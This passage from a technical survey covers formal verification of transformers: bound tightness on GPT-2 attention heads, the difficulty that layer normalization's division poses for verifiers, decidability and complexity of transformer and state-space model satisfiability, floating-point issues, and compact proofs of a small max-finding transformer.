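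Much of the softmax error on trained heads is also harmless. Overestimating a position's weight raises the upper bound only if that position's value is above the head's output, and most of the error in GPT-2 falls on positions with little attention and low values.

### Why bounding one operation at a time loses tightness

CROWN bounds each operation separately with straight lines, and Ataei shows how this can loosen the combined bound. The function x² + y² has a maximum of ρ² on a disc of radius ρ around zero. Over the disc, x ranges from −ρ to ρ. Any straight line above x² must be at least ρ² at both ends of this range, so it must also be at least ρ² in the middle. The same is true of y². Both middles occur at x = y = 0, so the combined upper bound there is at least 2ρ², twice the true maximum.

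The relaxation avoids this because the new variables for x² and y² must together stay below ρ². The loss from bounding each square with its own line grows with the number of squares. Layer normalization in GPT-2 computes the variance of 768 numbers, and bounding each square separately overestimates the variance term by a factor of 767.

Ataei tested this explanation on GPT-2 blocks by looking at the part of a block's output that a linear approximation misses. Across 132 cases, the sum of the separate maxima implied that CROWN would overestimate this part by a factor of 33 to 722, with a median of 140. In the 96 cases with the smallest perturbations, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as predicted, and the cases with the largest predicted errors were nearly always those with the largest actual errors.

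The GELU activation and the products of attention weights and values accounted for 79% to 92% of the summed predicted looseness. Softmax, the query-key products and everything else accounted for at most about a fifth. The query-key product makes the exact problem hard, but CROWN loses most of its precision elsewhere on a whole block.

### Results on all 144 heads

Ataei compared the relaxation with CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, using five short English texts. Each head received the vectors for the first five tokens of a text, and each vector could move in any direction by a fixed percentage of its length. The table shows how far each method overestimated the largest output, as a share of the output's actual range. The figures are medians over 720 combinations of head and text.

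| Size of the change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Score intervals | Conic relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

When the change doubles, the relaxation's error as a share of the movement also doubles, as expected from second-order accuracy. For small changes, CROWN's error also shrinks at about this rate or faster, but from a much higher level. The relaxation was typically 7 to 22 times as tight as CROWN and α-CROWN when the query could vary, and about 4 to 5 times as tight when it was fixed. It gave a tighter bound in all 5,760 comparisons. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 rounds made almost no difference.

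The score-interval column shows a simpler bound that, like Vertex-Softmax, treats scores and values separately. Its error stays at nearly the same share of the movement, so it is worse than CROWN for the two smaller changes and better for the two larger ones. This may help explain why Vertex-CROWN improved most on CROWN when the pixel changes were large.

The extra precision makes the relaxation slower. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds per head, while CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. With 13 tokens instead of five, it took 382 seconds, because the matrix of products has about 2,500 rows. Ataei proposes a smaller version whose size grows linearly with the length of the text, but did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

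The perturbations are also small, because GPT-2's attention scores are so sensitive that the most accurate regime ends when the vectors change by about 0.4% of their length. Splitting cases helps with larger changes. For changes of 1% on one of the texts, it reduced the median uncertainty about the worst case from 8.7% of the output's movement to 2.0%, using up to 24 solver runs per head.

The main limitation is that the bounds apply to one head at a time, and only to changes in the vectors after layer normalization. A proof about GPT-2's next word would have to bound every computation from the text to that word, including those in the blocks where CROWN's bounds can be more than a hundred times too large.

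In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start one step earlier, with changes to the embeddings before layer normalization. They ask whether the same position gets the most attention under all such changes. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the answer depends only on the differences between them. They write each difference as a quadratic polynomial, which keeps the query-key products exact, and add an error term for layer normalization.

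In the first layer of GPT-2 small, with changes of up to 0.001 in each coordinate, this method proved that the most attended position stays the same in 70.2% of cases. CROWN proved this in 43.5%, and attacks showed that no method could prove it in more than 72.7%. The proofs also revealed a difference between two first-layer heads that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated words. With changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues proved that one head keeps its focus in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other in only one sentence.

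In the second layer, their method reached 47.9% and CROWN only 0.2%. They attribute CROWN's low figure to its handling of softmax, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the query-key products. Their second-layer figure is not strictly proven, because it relies on an error estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor. The same is true of their result for the whole of GPT-2 small, where the predicted next token stayed the same for 20 of 50 inputs under changes of up to 0.002. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbour.

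## Layer normalization and the transformer that drops its division

Most of the transformer proofs described so far avoid an operation that nearly every language model uses, the division in layer normalization. For a vector x with d entries, layer normalization turns each entry xᵢ into

γᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ, where σ = √(v + ε).

Here μ is the mean of the entries, v is the average of their squared deviations from μ, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. The small constant ε, often 0.00001, prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean and applying the scale and shift are linear steps, which a verifier can handle exactly. The division is harder because the divisor, σ, depends on every entry of the vector.

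The other common choice, RMS normalization, divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting the mean. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that neighbouring layers can absorb the linear steps, which leaves the same kind of division in both cases.

### Why the division is hard to bound

Two entries are enough to show the problem. Let c be half their difference. The deviations from the mean are then c and −c, and the first output, before the learned scale and shift, is

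c/√(c² + ε).

For any c between 1 and 3, this output is almost exactly 1, because the numerator and denominator grow together. A verifier that bounds them separately gets a range of about 1 to 3 for each, so it can only place the output between about 1/3 and 3.

The function itself is very sensitive near c = 0, where its slope is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001. The output jumps from −0.95 to 0.95 as c moves from −0.01 to 0.01. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, proves a similar limit for RMS normalization on vectors of any length. The distance the output moves is at most the distance the input moves, multiplied by 1/√ε and by the largest learned scale. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit for layer normalization also grows as 1/√ε; without ε, there is no limit.

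GPT-2 small has 25 normalization layers, two in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end. Multiplying together a limit of 316 for each layer gives about 10⁶², which is too large to be useful in a proof. Trained models rarely come close to this worst case, because it requires vectors whose entries are all nearly equal. Heimersheim notes that σ varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, where it is much larger. To get a useful bound, a verifier needs to prove that σ stays well above zero over the whole perturbation set.

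Bounding layer normalization one operation at a time works poorly. The 2020 method of Shi and colleagues does this, bounding in turn the square of each deviation from the mean, the average of the squares, the square root of that average, its reciprocal, and the product of the reciprocal and the deviation. If a deviation's range includes zero, the method uses zero as the lower bound on its square, because any other tangent line would go negative and make the square root invalid.

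Suppose a word's embedding has 256 entries, each 1 above or below the mean, so σ is about 1. The perturbation set contains every vector within a Euclidean distance of 1.5 of this embedding. Any single deviation from the mean can reach zero, so the verifier uses a lower bound of zero for each squared deviation and √ε, or about 0.003, for σ. But the deviations cannot all reach zero at once. They form a vector of length 16, and a perturbation of 1.5 can shorten it to no less than 14.5, so σ is always at least 14.5/16, or about 0.91. The verifier therefore allows the division to multiply an entry by as much as 316, when the true limit is about 1.1.

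### The cost of the division in small text models

To measure this effect, Shi and colleagues trained three versions of their sentiment classifiers. The standard version normalizes once after the embeddings and twice in each layer. The second has no normalization, and the third keeps everything except the division by σ. The table shows average Euclidean distances for changes to one word's embedding. As before, the last column divides the certified radius by the distance to the nearest replacement word that changes the answer.

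| Model | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.384 | 0.13% |
| | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.905 | 49% |
| | No division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.507 | 0.016% |
| | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.042 | 15% |
| | No division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
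| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.630 | 0.082% |
| | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.628 | 71% |
| | No division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.649 | 0.017% |
| | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.610 | 50% |
| | No division | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |

The radii are not directly comparable, because the nearest word that changes the answer is 14 to 25 times as far away in the standard models. The shares are a fairer measure, and dropping the division raises them by a factor of several hundred to about 3,000. They also rise sharply under other measures of distance. On the one-layer Yelp model, the share rises from 0.17% to 27% when ε limits the change to each coordinate, and from 0.011% to 13% when it limits the sum of the changes.

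Dropping the division lowered accuracy by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points on Yelp and raised it by 0.2 and 1.0 points on SST. Removing normalization entirely gave nearly the same results as removing only the division, as one would expect if the division makes verification difficult and the other steps are linear. But these models have only one or two layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a large language model could do without the division.

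### Batch normalization becomes a constant

Batch normalization also divides by a standard deviation, but it computes one for each coordinate across a batch of training examples. After training, it uses fixed averages of these statistics for every input, so the function c/√(c² + ε) becomes c/s for some constant s. If s is 2 and c lies between 1 and 3, the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and a verifier can compute that range exactly. Layer and RMS normalization instead compute a new divisor for every vector, even after training.

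This is why the two vision transformers that Ladner and colleagues describe use batch normalization. However, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that batch normalization performs worse in language models, because the statistics during training differ from those during use.

### Bounding the division directly

Verifiers for text have also mostly avoided layer normalization's division. Liu and colleagues left it out of their standard models, and Ataei studied only changes made after the division. Ataei also treated the last divisor as a constant when relating a head's output to the margin between two words.

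Baroni and colleagues measured the error that a constant divisor causes in a different task, estimating the direct effect of removing an attention head from GPT-2 small. The average error was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero in a version of the model without normalization. The perturbations that Ataei studied are much smaller changes than removing a head, so a constant divisor probably causes much less error for them.

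Zhang and colleagues, whose work on GPT-2's attention heads appeared in 2026, keep the division and use two facts about its result. Before the learned scale and shift, the d outputs add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most d. If one output is z, the others must add up to −z, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at z²/(d − 1). So z² + z²/(d − 1) is at most d, which gives

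|z| ≤ √(d − 1).

This limit holds no matter how large the perturbation is or how loose the bounds from earlier layers are. With two entries, it narrows the range from [1/3, 3] to [1/3, 1]. It therefore stops errors from growing without limit across many layers, but only at the output of each normalization. The bounds can widen again in the attention and feed-forward parts that follow.

The limit is also loose for wide models. GPT-2 small has 768 entries per vector, so each output can range from -27.7 to 27.7, although the root mean square of the outputs is about 1. One entry can reach 27.7 only if all the others are close to zero, and limiting each entry separately ignores this constraint.

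The position of the normalization also matters. BERT-tiny, a two-layer text model, normalizes after each part, so no division comes between the changed embeddings and the first attention scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't need an error term for those scores, although they need one for GPT-2.

For later layers, the method approximates all the preceding layers together by a linear function around the original input, then adds a term for the error. This avoids bounding each division separately. With changes of up to 0.002 in each coordinate, the method found that BERT-tiny's answer stayed the same for 95% of inputs, while attacks showed that the true figure was at most 98%.

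That result is not strictly proven, because it uses the same kind of sampled error estimate as the results for the deeper layers of GPT-2. A proven limit on the error exists, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. Strict proofs for deep networks with standard normalization would therefore probably give much weaker guarantees than these figures.

### Removing normalization from trained GPT-2 models

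Heimersheim used GPT-2 small to test whether language models need the division, which is hard to bound. The aim was to make the model easier to interpret rather than easier to verify. Heimersheim replaced σ with a constant, its average over a few texts, which makes the whole normalization step linear.

Replacing σ with a constant in every normalization layer at once broke the model beyond repair. Heimersheim instead changed one layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but came back down. The first token and end-of-text tokens needed a separate constant at first because of their larger σ. The process used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one graphics processor.

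The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token, so lower is better. On OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for the extra training, the best model without normalization had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that received the same extra training but kept normalization. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 without normalization and 2.850 with it.

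Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is like having 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, which is significant by modern standards, and does not expect developers to remove normalization from commercial models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 30.0% to 29.5%, but guessing would give 25%, so the drop is not very informative.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a penalty on differences in σ between positions, so that replacing σ with a constant disrupts the model less. The table compares losses on OpenWebText after equal amounts of extra training. The last column shows the increase in loss on a filtered version of the Pile, relative to the best model with normalization.

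| Model | Parameters | With normalization | Without | Increase | Increase on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 355 million | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Large | 774 million | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The drop in performance from removing normalization does not grow with model size over this range. More training did not eliminate this drop, however, so normalization seems to give a small but lasting benefit. The extra training data needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which suggests the method could work on larger models.

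On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. A very small number of texts caused this difference, and the two models had similar losses on 99.9% of the data. The filtered version of the Pile excludes texts with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as some control characters.

A plausible explanation is that normalization limits how large a vector can be when it enters the next part of the network, and the constant divisor removes that limit. This change makes the bounds easier to compute, but it may also degrade the model's worst-case behaviour.

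*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a gentler procedure that fades out all the internal normalization layers together and keeps the final one. On all four sizes of GPT-2, this procedure gave losses in the same range as those Baroni and colleagues reported.

Keeping the final division need not be a serious problem for a verifier, because dividing every token's score by the same positive number does not change which score is highest. If the model uses RMS normalization and adds no constants afterwards, a proof that the predicted token stays the same can ignore the final division. GPT-2 adds a learned shift after the division, so σ still has some influence on which token scores highest.

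### Simpler functions, and training without normalization

Another option is to train with a simpler function from the start. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces normalization with tanh(αx), applied to each entry separately with a learned α. Baroni and colleagues see its success as further evidence that language models can work without layer normalization.

Dynamic Tanh should be easier to bound than layer normalization because each output depends on only one input. It has no sums of squares or divisions, and the verifier can use its existing linear bounds for tanh.

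A constant divisor is easier to verify than tanh because it needs no approximation. A model the size of GPT-2 small would need 19,200 tanh units per token to replace its 25 normalization layers, and the verifier would have to relax each one. This comparison follows from the formulas. Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues tried to verify their models, but researchers have since built a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax attention for an exact solver and removed its normalization.

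GPT-2 learned nearly all of its capabilities while normalization kept its training stable, and removing the division afterward took only a small amount of extra training data. The experiments therefore show that a finished model can run without the division, but not that developers could have trained the model without it from the start.

Baroni and colleagues point to toy language models that Nabeshima trained without normalization in 2024, but expect that approach to work only for small models. *LipsFormer* (2023), a paper on vision transformers, reports that a single layer normalization could itself destabilise training when the learning rate did not start low, and attributes this to the unbounded slope near σ = 0. The paper replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, whose slope is bounded at the start of training. Some transformers with a built-in limit on sensitivity train without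 any normalization.

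## Transformers that read texts of any length

Most of the transformer proofs described so far cover small changes to the vectors of one text or image, so the number of positions stays the same. A broader question is whether any text, of any length, makes a model produce a given output. For a model that accepts or rejects each text, the satisfiability problem is to decide whether it accepts at least one text, and the emptiness problem is to decide whether it rejects them all. Many safety properties reduce to the emptiness problem. For example, to prove that a spam filter rejects every message containing certain keywords, we can show that there is no message that contains them and that the filter accepts.

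Testing a model on every text is infeasible even when the texts are short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of 10 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier limited to running the model on chosen texts must try them all in the worst case, since any text it skips could be the one that violates the property. A better method has to use the model's internal structure.

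### Checking an unlimited computation

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no algorithm can solve the satisfiability problem for transformer encoders as theorists usually define them. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, and the answer comes from the last position. The proof assumes exact numbers, embeddings that include each token's position, and hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among tied positions.

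The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tiles, rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The tiles form a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Each row can represent the tape of a Turing machine at one step of its computation, and the rules can force each row to follow from the one before. An algorithm that always decided whether a valid triangle exists could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

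The transformer does not have to solve the puzzle. The text lists the tiles row by row, and the model only checks them. With the tiles numbered in order, the first three rows are

1
2 3
4 5 6

The tile below a tile in row r comes r positions later, so tile 3, in row 2, is above tile 5. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position. In the third layer, three attention heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, and a ReLU network checks the rules. The fourth layer passes the result to the last position. The model accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

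Every number in this computation grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so the construction still works if the number of bits grows logarithmically with the length. The theorem rules out any sound and complete verifier that always finishes for this class of models, but not incomplete methods such as linear bound propagation.

Sälzer and colleagues left out models that write text, for which the problem is even more clearly undecidable. A decoder that can write any number of intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023).

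### Softmax and equations in whole numbers

Hard attention is a simplification, and the 2024 proof left open whether softmax makes the problem easier. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem is still undecidable for softmax transformers, even with two attention layers, no masks and no information about positions. Such a model's output can depend only on how often each token occurs, but this is enough to express equations.

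If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight, and the head computes a plain average. For the text aaabb followed by an end marker, the first layer can compute each token's share of the six positions, which is 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for the marker. A ReLU network then keeps the number 1/2 at every position that holds an a and replaces it with zero elsewhere. The second layer averages the results and gets 3 × 1/2 ÷ 6 = 1/4, the square of a's share, which shows that two rounds of averaging can multiply two numbers that depend on the text.

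The model can now check whether x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's. Dividing both sides by the square of the text's length turns this into an equation between shares. For a text of six tokens with three a's and two b's, it becomes 1/4 − 2/9 = 1/36. This is true, so the model accepts the text, which gives the solution x = 3, y = 2. More complicated polynomial equations need more kinds of token but no more attention layers, because extra variables can stand for intermediate products. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which settled David Hilbert's tenth problem.

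These models are also specially constructed, but transformers can learn to compute some nonlinear properties of this kind through training. In experiments, transformers learned to recognise texts in which the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's.

### What a fixed number of bits changes

One simple way to make the problem decidable is to limit the length of the text, as deployed language models do. The problem is then NP-complete if we write the limit with one mark per token and NEXPTIME-complete if we write it in binary, much as for the repeated ReLU blocks described earlier.

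The other is to store every number in a fixed number of bits, as computers normally do. Sälzer and colleagues (2024) studied this case for encoders whose position information repeats after a fixed number of tokens. If such a model accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. With a fixed number of bits, the model can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a longer text must contain stretches we can cut without changing the answer. A verifier can therefore guess a text of at most that length and run the model on it, which places the problem in NEXPTIME.

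The same paper proves NEXPTIME-hardness when the position information can be arbitrary. The hardness proof needs a model that rejects texts longer than an exponentially large limit. If the position information repeats before that limit, the model cannot use it to detect when a text has reached the limit.

A problem can be decidable but impractical to solve. For example, a single vector in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it has 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible values, a number with 3,700 digits.

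*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for another kind of fixed-precision transformer. In this model, each attention head copies the vector from the single position with the highest score. Position information comes only from masks, which can restrict each position to attending to earlier ones. If several earlier positions tie for the highest score, the head can pick the most recent.

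This is enough to check a counter. Consider a text such as

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # … 1111 b #

in which each block contains a four-digit binary number, a symbol and an end mark. At each mark, attention finds the previous mark, and ReLUs check that the number has increased by one. If the model also requires the text to begin with 0000 and end with 1111, it accepts only texts with 16 blocks. With N digits it needs 2ᴺ blocks, although the model's own size grows only polynomially with N.

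If the counter returns to zero whenever it reaches its maximum, each full count forms a row of 2ᴺ symbols. The attention score can count how many binary digits two blocks have in common, so the highest-scoring block is the most recent one with the same number. That block holds the symbol directly above in the previous row. The model can therefore check a computation on a tape with 2ᴺ cells, for any number of steps, so finding an accepted text is as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE.

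Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem is no harder than that by translating each transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events in a sequence. The formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description, and a known algorithm tests it with memory polynomial in the formula's length.

The table compares the assumptions behind these results, all at fixed precision.

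| Attention | Position information | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or averaging hard attention | Repeats after a fixed number of tokens | In NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or averaging hard attention | Arbitrary | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |
| One position, earliest match | Mask that hides later tokens | In NEXPTIME |
| One position, most recent match | Mask that hides later tokens | EXPSPACE-complete |

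The last two rows of the table differ only in how the head breaks ties. The most recent match can keep changing as the text goes on, which lets the model compare each row in the text with the one before. The earliest match stays the same once it has appeared.

The EXPSPACE result does not automatically extend to softmax transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their transformers can recognise everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, but that the reverse may not hold. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) includes a similar caveat about its results on what such models can recognise.

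### Why compact models are hard to check

The counter construction also shows that transformers can describe some sets of texts very compactly. Bergsträßer and colleagues build a transformer of size polynomial in n that checks the work of a machine counting through every number with 2ⁿ binary digits. The shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

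A finite automaton, which reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, would need an enormous number of states to do the same job. If an automaton accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states, because a longer path would pass through some state twice and we could cut out the loop. An automaton equivalent to this transformer therefore needs more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. A recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each has at most 2 to the power kD states, so kD must be at least about 2ⁿ to match the transformer. Transformers can thus be doubly exponentially more succinct than automata and exponentially more succinct than recurrent networks.

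This helps explain why verification takes so much computation. Emptiness is easy to decide for an automaton, since we only need to check whether the transitions from the start ever lead to an accepting state. But a transformer may be a compressed description of an automaton far too large to write down. The EXPSPACE result implies that every verification method needs exponential memory on some instances.

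Checking whether two transformers accept the same texts, for example after compressing one of them, is also EXPSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as emptiness, because checking emptiness is the same as comparing a model with one that rejects everything. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might be easier to verify. They describe as mixed the evidence on whether training produces such compact models.

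### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that replace attention with a running state. At each token xₜ, a layer updates its state by

hₜ = G(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ),

where G is a matrix that controls how much of the old state remains and u adds new information.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that satisfiability is undecidable for state space models too. Their proof uses a machine that can increase, decrease and test for zero each of two counters, which makes it as powerful as a Turing machine. The text lists the machine's steps, and the first layer adds up the increases and decreases to find each counter's value. The rest of the model checks that every step was allowed. The proof works even when the matrix G is constant.

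A counter cannot exceed the length of the text, so the number of bits again needs to grow only logarithmically with the length. Bollig's undecidability proof for recurrent networks needs much more precision. It depends on whether two growing strings of binary digits can ever be equal, and it stores them as fractions, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the length of the text.

With a fixed number of bits, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for state-space models in which G is diagonal and can depend on the token. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and its hardest problems are easier than those of EXPSPACE. Polynomial memory is enough here because the verifier can guess the text one token at a time and remember only the current state. With masked attention, a small running state is not enough because the verifier may need to look back at any earlier position.

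This makes state-space models easier to verify than masked hard-attention transformers of the same size. But the succinctness results apply to state-space models as well as recurrent networks, so a state-space model that does the same job as a transformer may have to be exponentially larger, which could cancel out the advantage.

### Transformer programs and weighted automata

Another approach is to verify a simpler object instead of the transformer. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. Its main operation counts the positions so far that satisfy a condition. For example, a program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets. It accepts if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals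 are equal at the end.

Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, in which every variable is a stream of values. Each count becomes its previous value plus one or zero. An existing tool, Kind2, can then prove that two programs accept the same texts, or find a text on which they differ.

They used this to search for smaller programs equivalent to a given one. Whenever a candidate failed the check, its counterexample guided the next attempt. Within a limit of 300 seconds, the method succeeded on 15 of 18 test languages, with 10 to 91 seconds spent on verification. It succeeded on 11 of the 18 in a harder task, where the program had to match a set of labelled examples and also satisfy a partial specification.

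Emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP as well, so no tool can succeed on every program. A bigger limitation is that the proofs apply to the programs and not to any neural network. Jiang and colleagues find the programs by random local search, and they know of no method for extracting C-RASP from trained transformers. The language may also leave out some of what transformers learn. C-RASP can express only linear conditions on the number of times each token occurs, whereas the learned property described earlier compares a square with a count.

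Agarwal and colleagues use a weighted automaton to approximate a transformer with one attention layer. A weighted automaton has a number on each transition. It scores a text by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the products.

The first step is to rewrite softmax attention as a recurrent computation that keeps running totals for the numerator and denominator. These totals depend on the last token's query, so a network reading from left to right would need separate totals for every possible last token. The second step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output on that beginning followed by that ending. Standard linear algebra then compresses the table into an automaton.

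The table grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings and endings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it already has about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on real transformers because of this growth.

In general, the automaton also only approximates the transformer. An attention head that averages over all positions can compute the fraction of a's in a text. For one a followed by k b's, this fraction is 1/(k + 1), and no finite weighted automaton gives this value for every k. A proof about the automaton would therefore apply to the transformer only if it accounted for the approximation error.

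### Proofs about the program that runs

Finite precision makes satisfiability decidable, but the rounding described earlier can invalidate proofs about exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives a simple example. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. For the second input, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but the 32-bit format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381, which makes the fraction too small.

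The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Different software and hardware may add the terms of a dot product in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore state their fixed-precision results for one fixed order of evaluation. Manino and colleagues cite earlier studies in which numerical differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

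One solution is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers from exhaustive testing or from how they had built the programs. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference.

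## Proving the accuracy of a transformer that finds the largest number

If a model reads only short sequences from a small vocabulary, a verifier can prove its accuracy by running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out, and they used such an account of a small transformer to prove how often the transformer is right.

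The transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The model has one layer, one attention head and 32 entries per vector. Gross and colleagues left out the feed-forward part, normalization and bias terms, so softmax is the only nonlinear operation. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

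The largest of four numbers has an exact definition, unlike the right answer for an image, so a proof can address correctness instead of robustness around one input. The models make a few mistakes, so Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of all inputs that a model answers correctly. Testing a random sample would give a good estimate of this share, but not a guarantee. The proofs also bound the accuracy on separate groups of inputs, which gives a guarantee even if some inputs are more common than others.

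### How the models find the largest number

The attention scores depend almost entirely on the number receiving attention, and hardly at all on the number at the last position, which supplies the query. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number receiving attention increases by 1. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller.

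The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's output score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs contain nothing larger. The order of the numbers and the residual connection, which carries the last number directly to the output, have little effect.

Inputs with numbers close to the maximum are the hardest. For the input 40, 41, 40, 40, the number 41 gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, only slightly more than the three 40s combined.

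### From brute force to shorter proofs

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is a run of that program on one model's weights. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the run's arithmetic operations.

The first way to shorten the proof uses the structure of attention. On the input 17, 60, 5, 30, the model is right if 60 has a positive margin over every wrong answer. As with the GPT-2 heads, multiplying each margin by softmax's denominator turns it into a sum with one term per position and keeps its sign. With the last number fixed at 30, each term depends only on the number at its own position, if we ignore the small effect of order. Replacing both 17 and 5 with whichever has the smaller term therefore can't raise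 the sum. So if the model is right on 17, 60, 17, 30 and on 5, 60, 5, 30, it is also right on the original input. The program allows for the effect of order by assuming the worst order in each case.

The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. With a vocabulary of v numbers and inputs of length K, the amount of computation grows as v³K² instead of exponentially in K.

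Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. One option is to group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst effect that any of them could have. The program then counts an input as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest.

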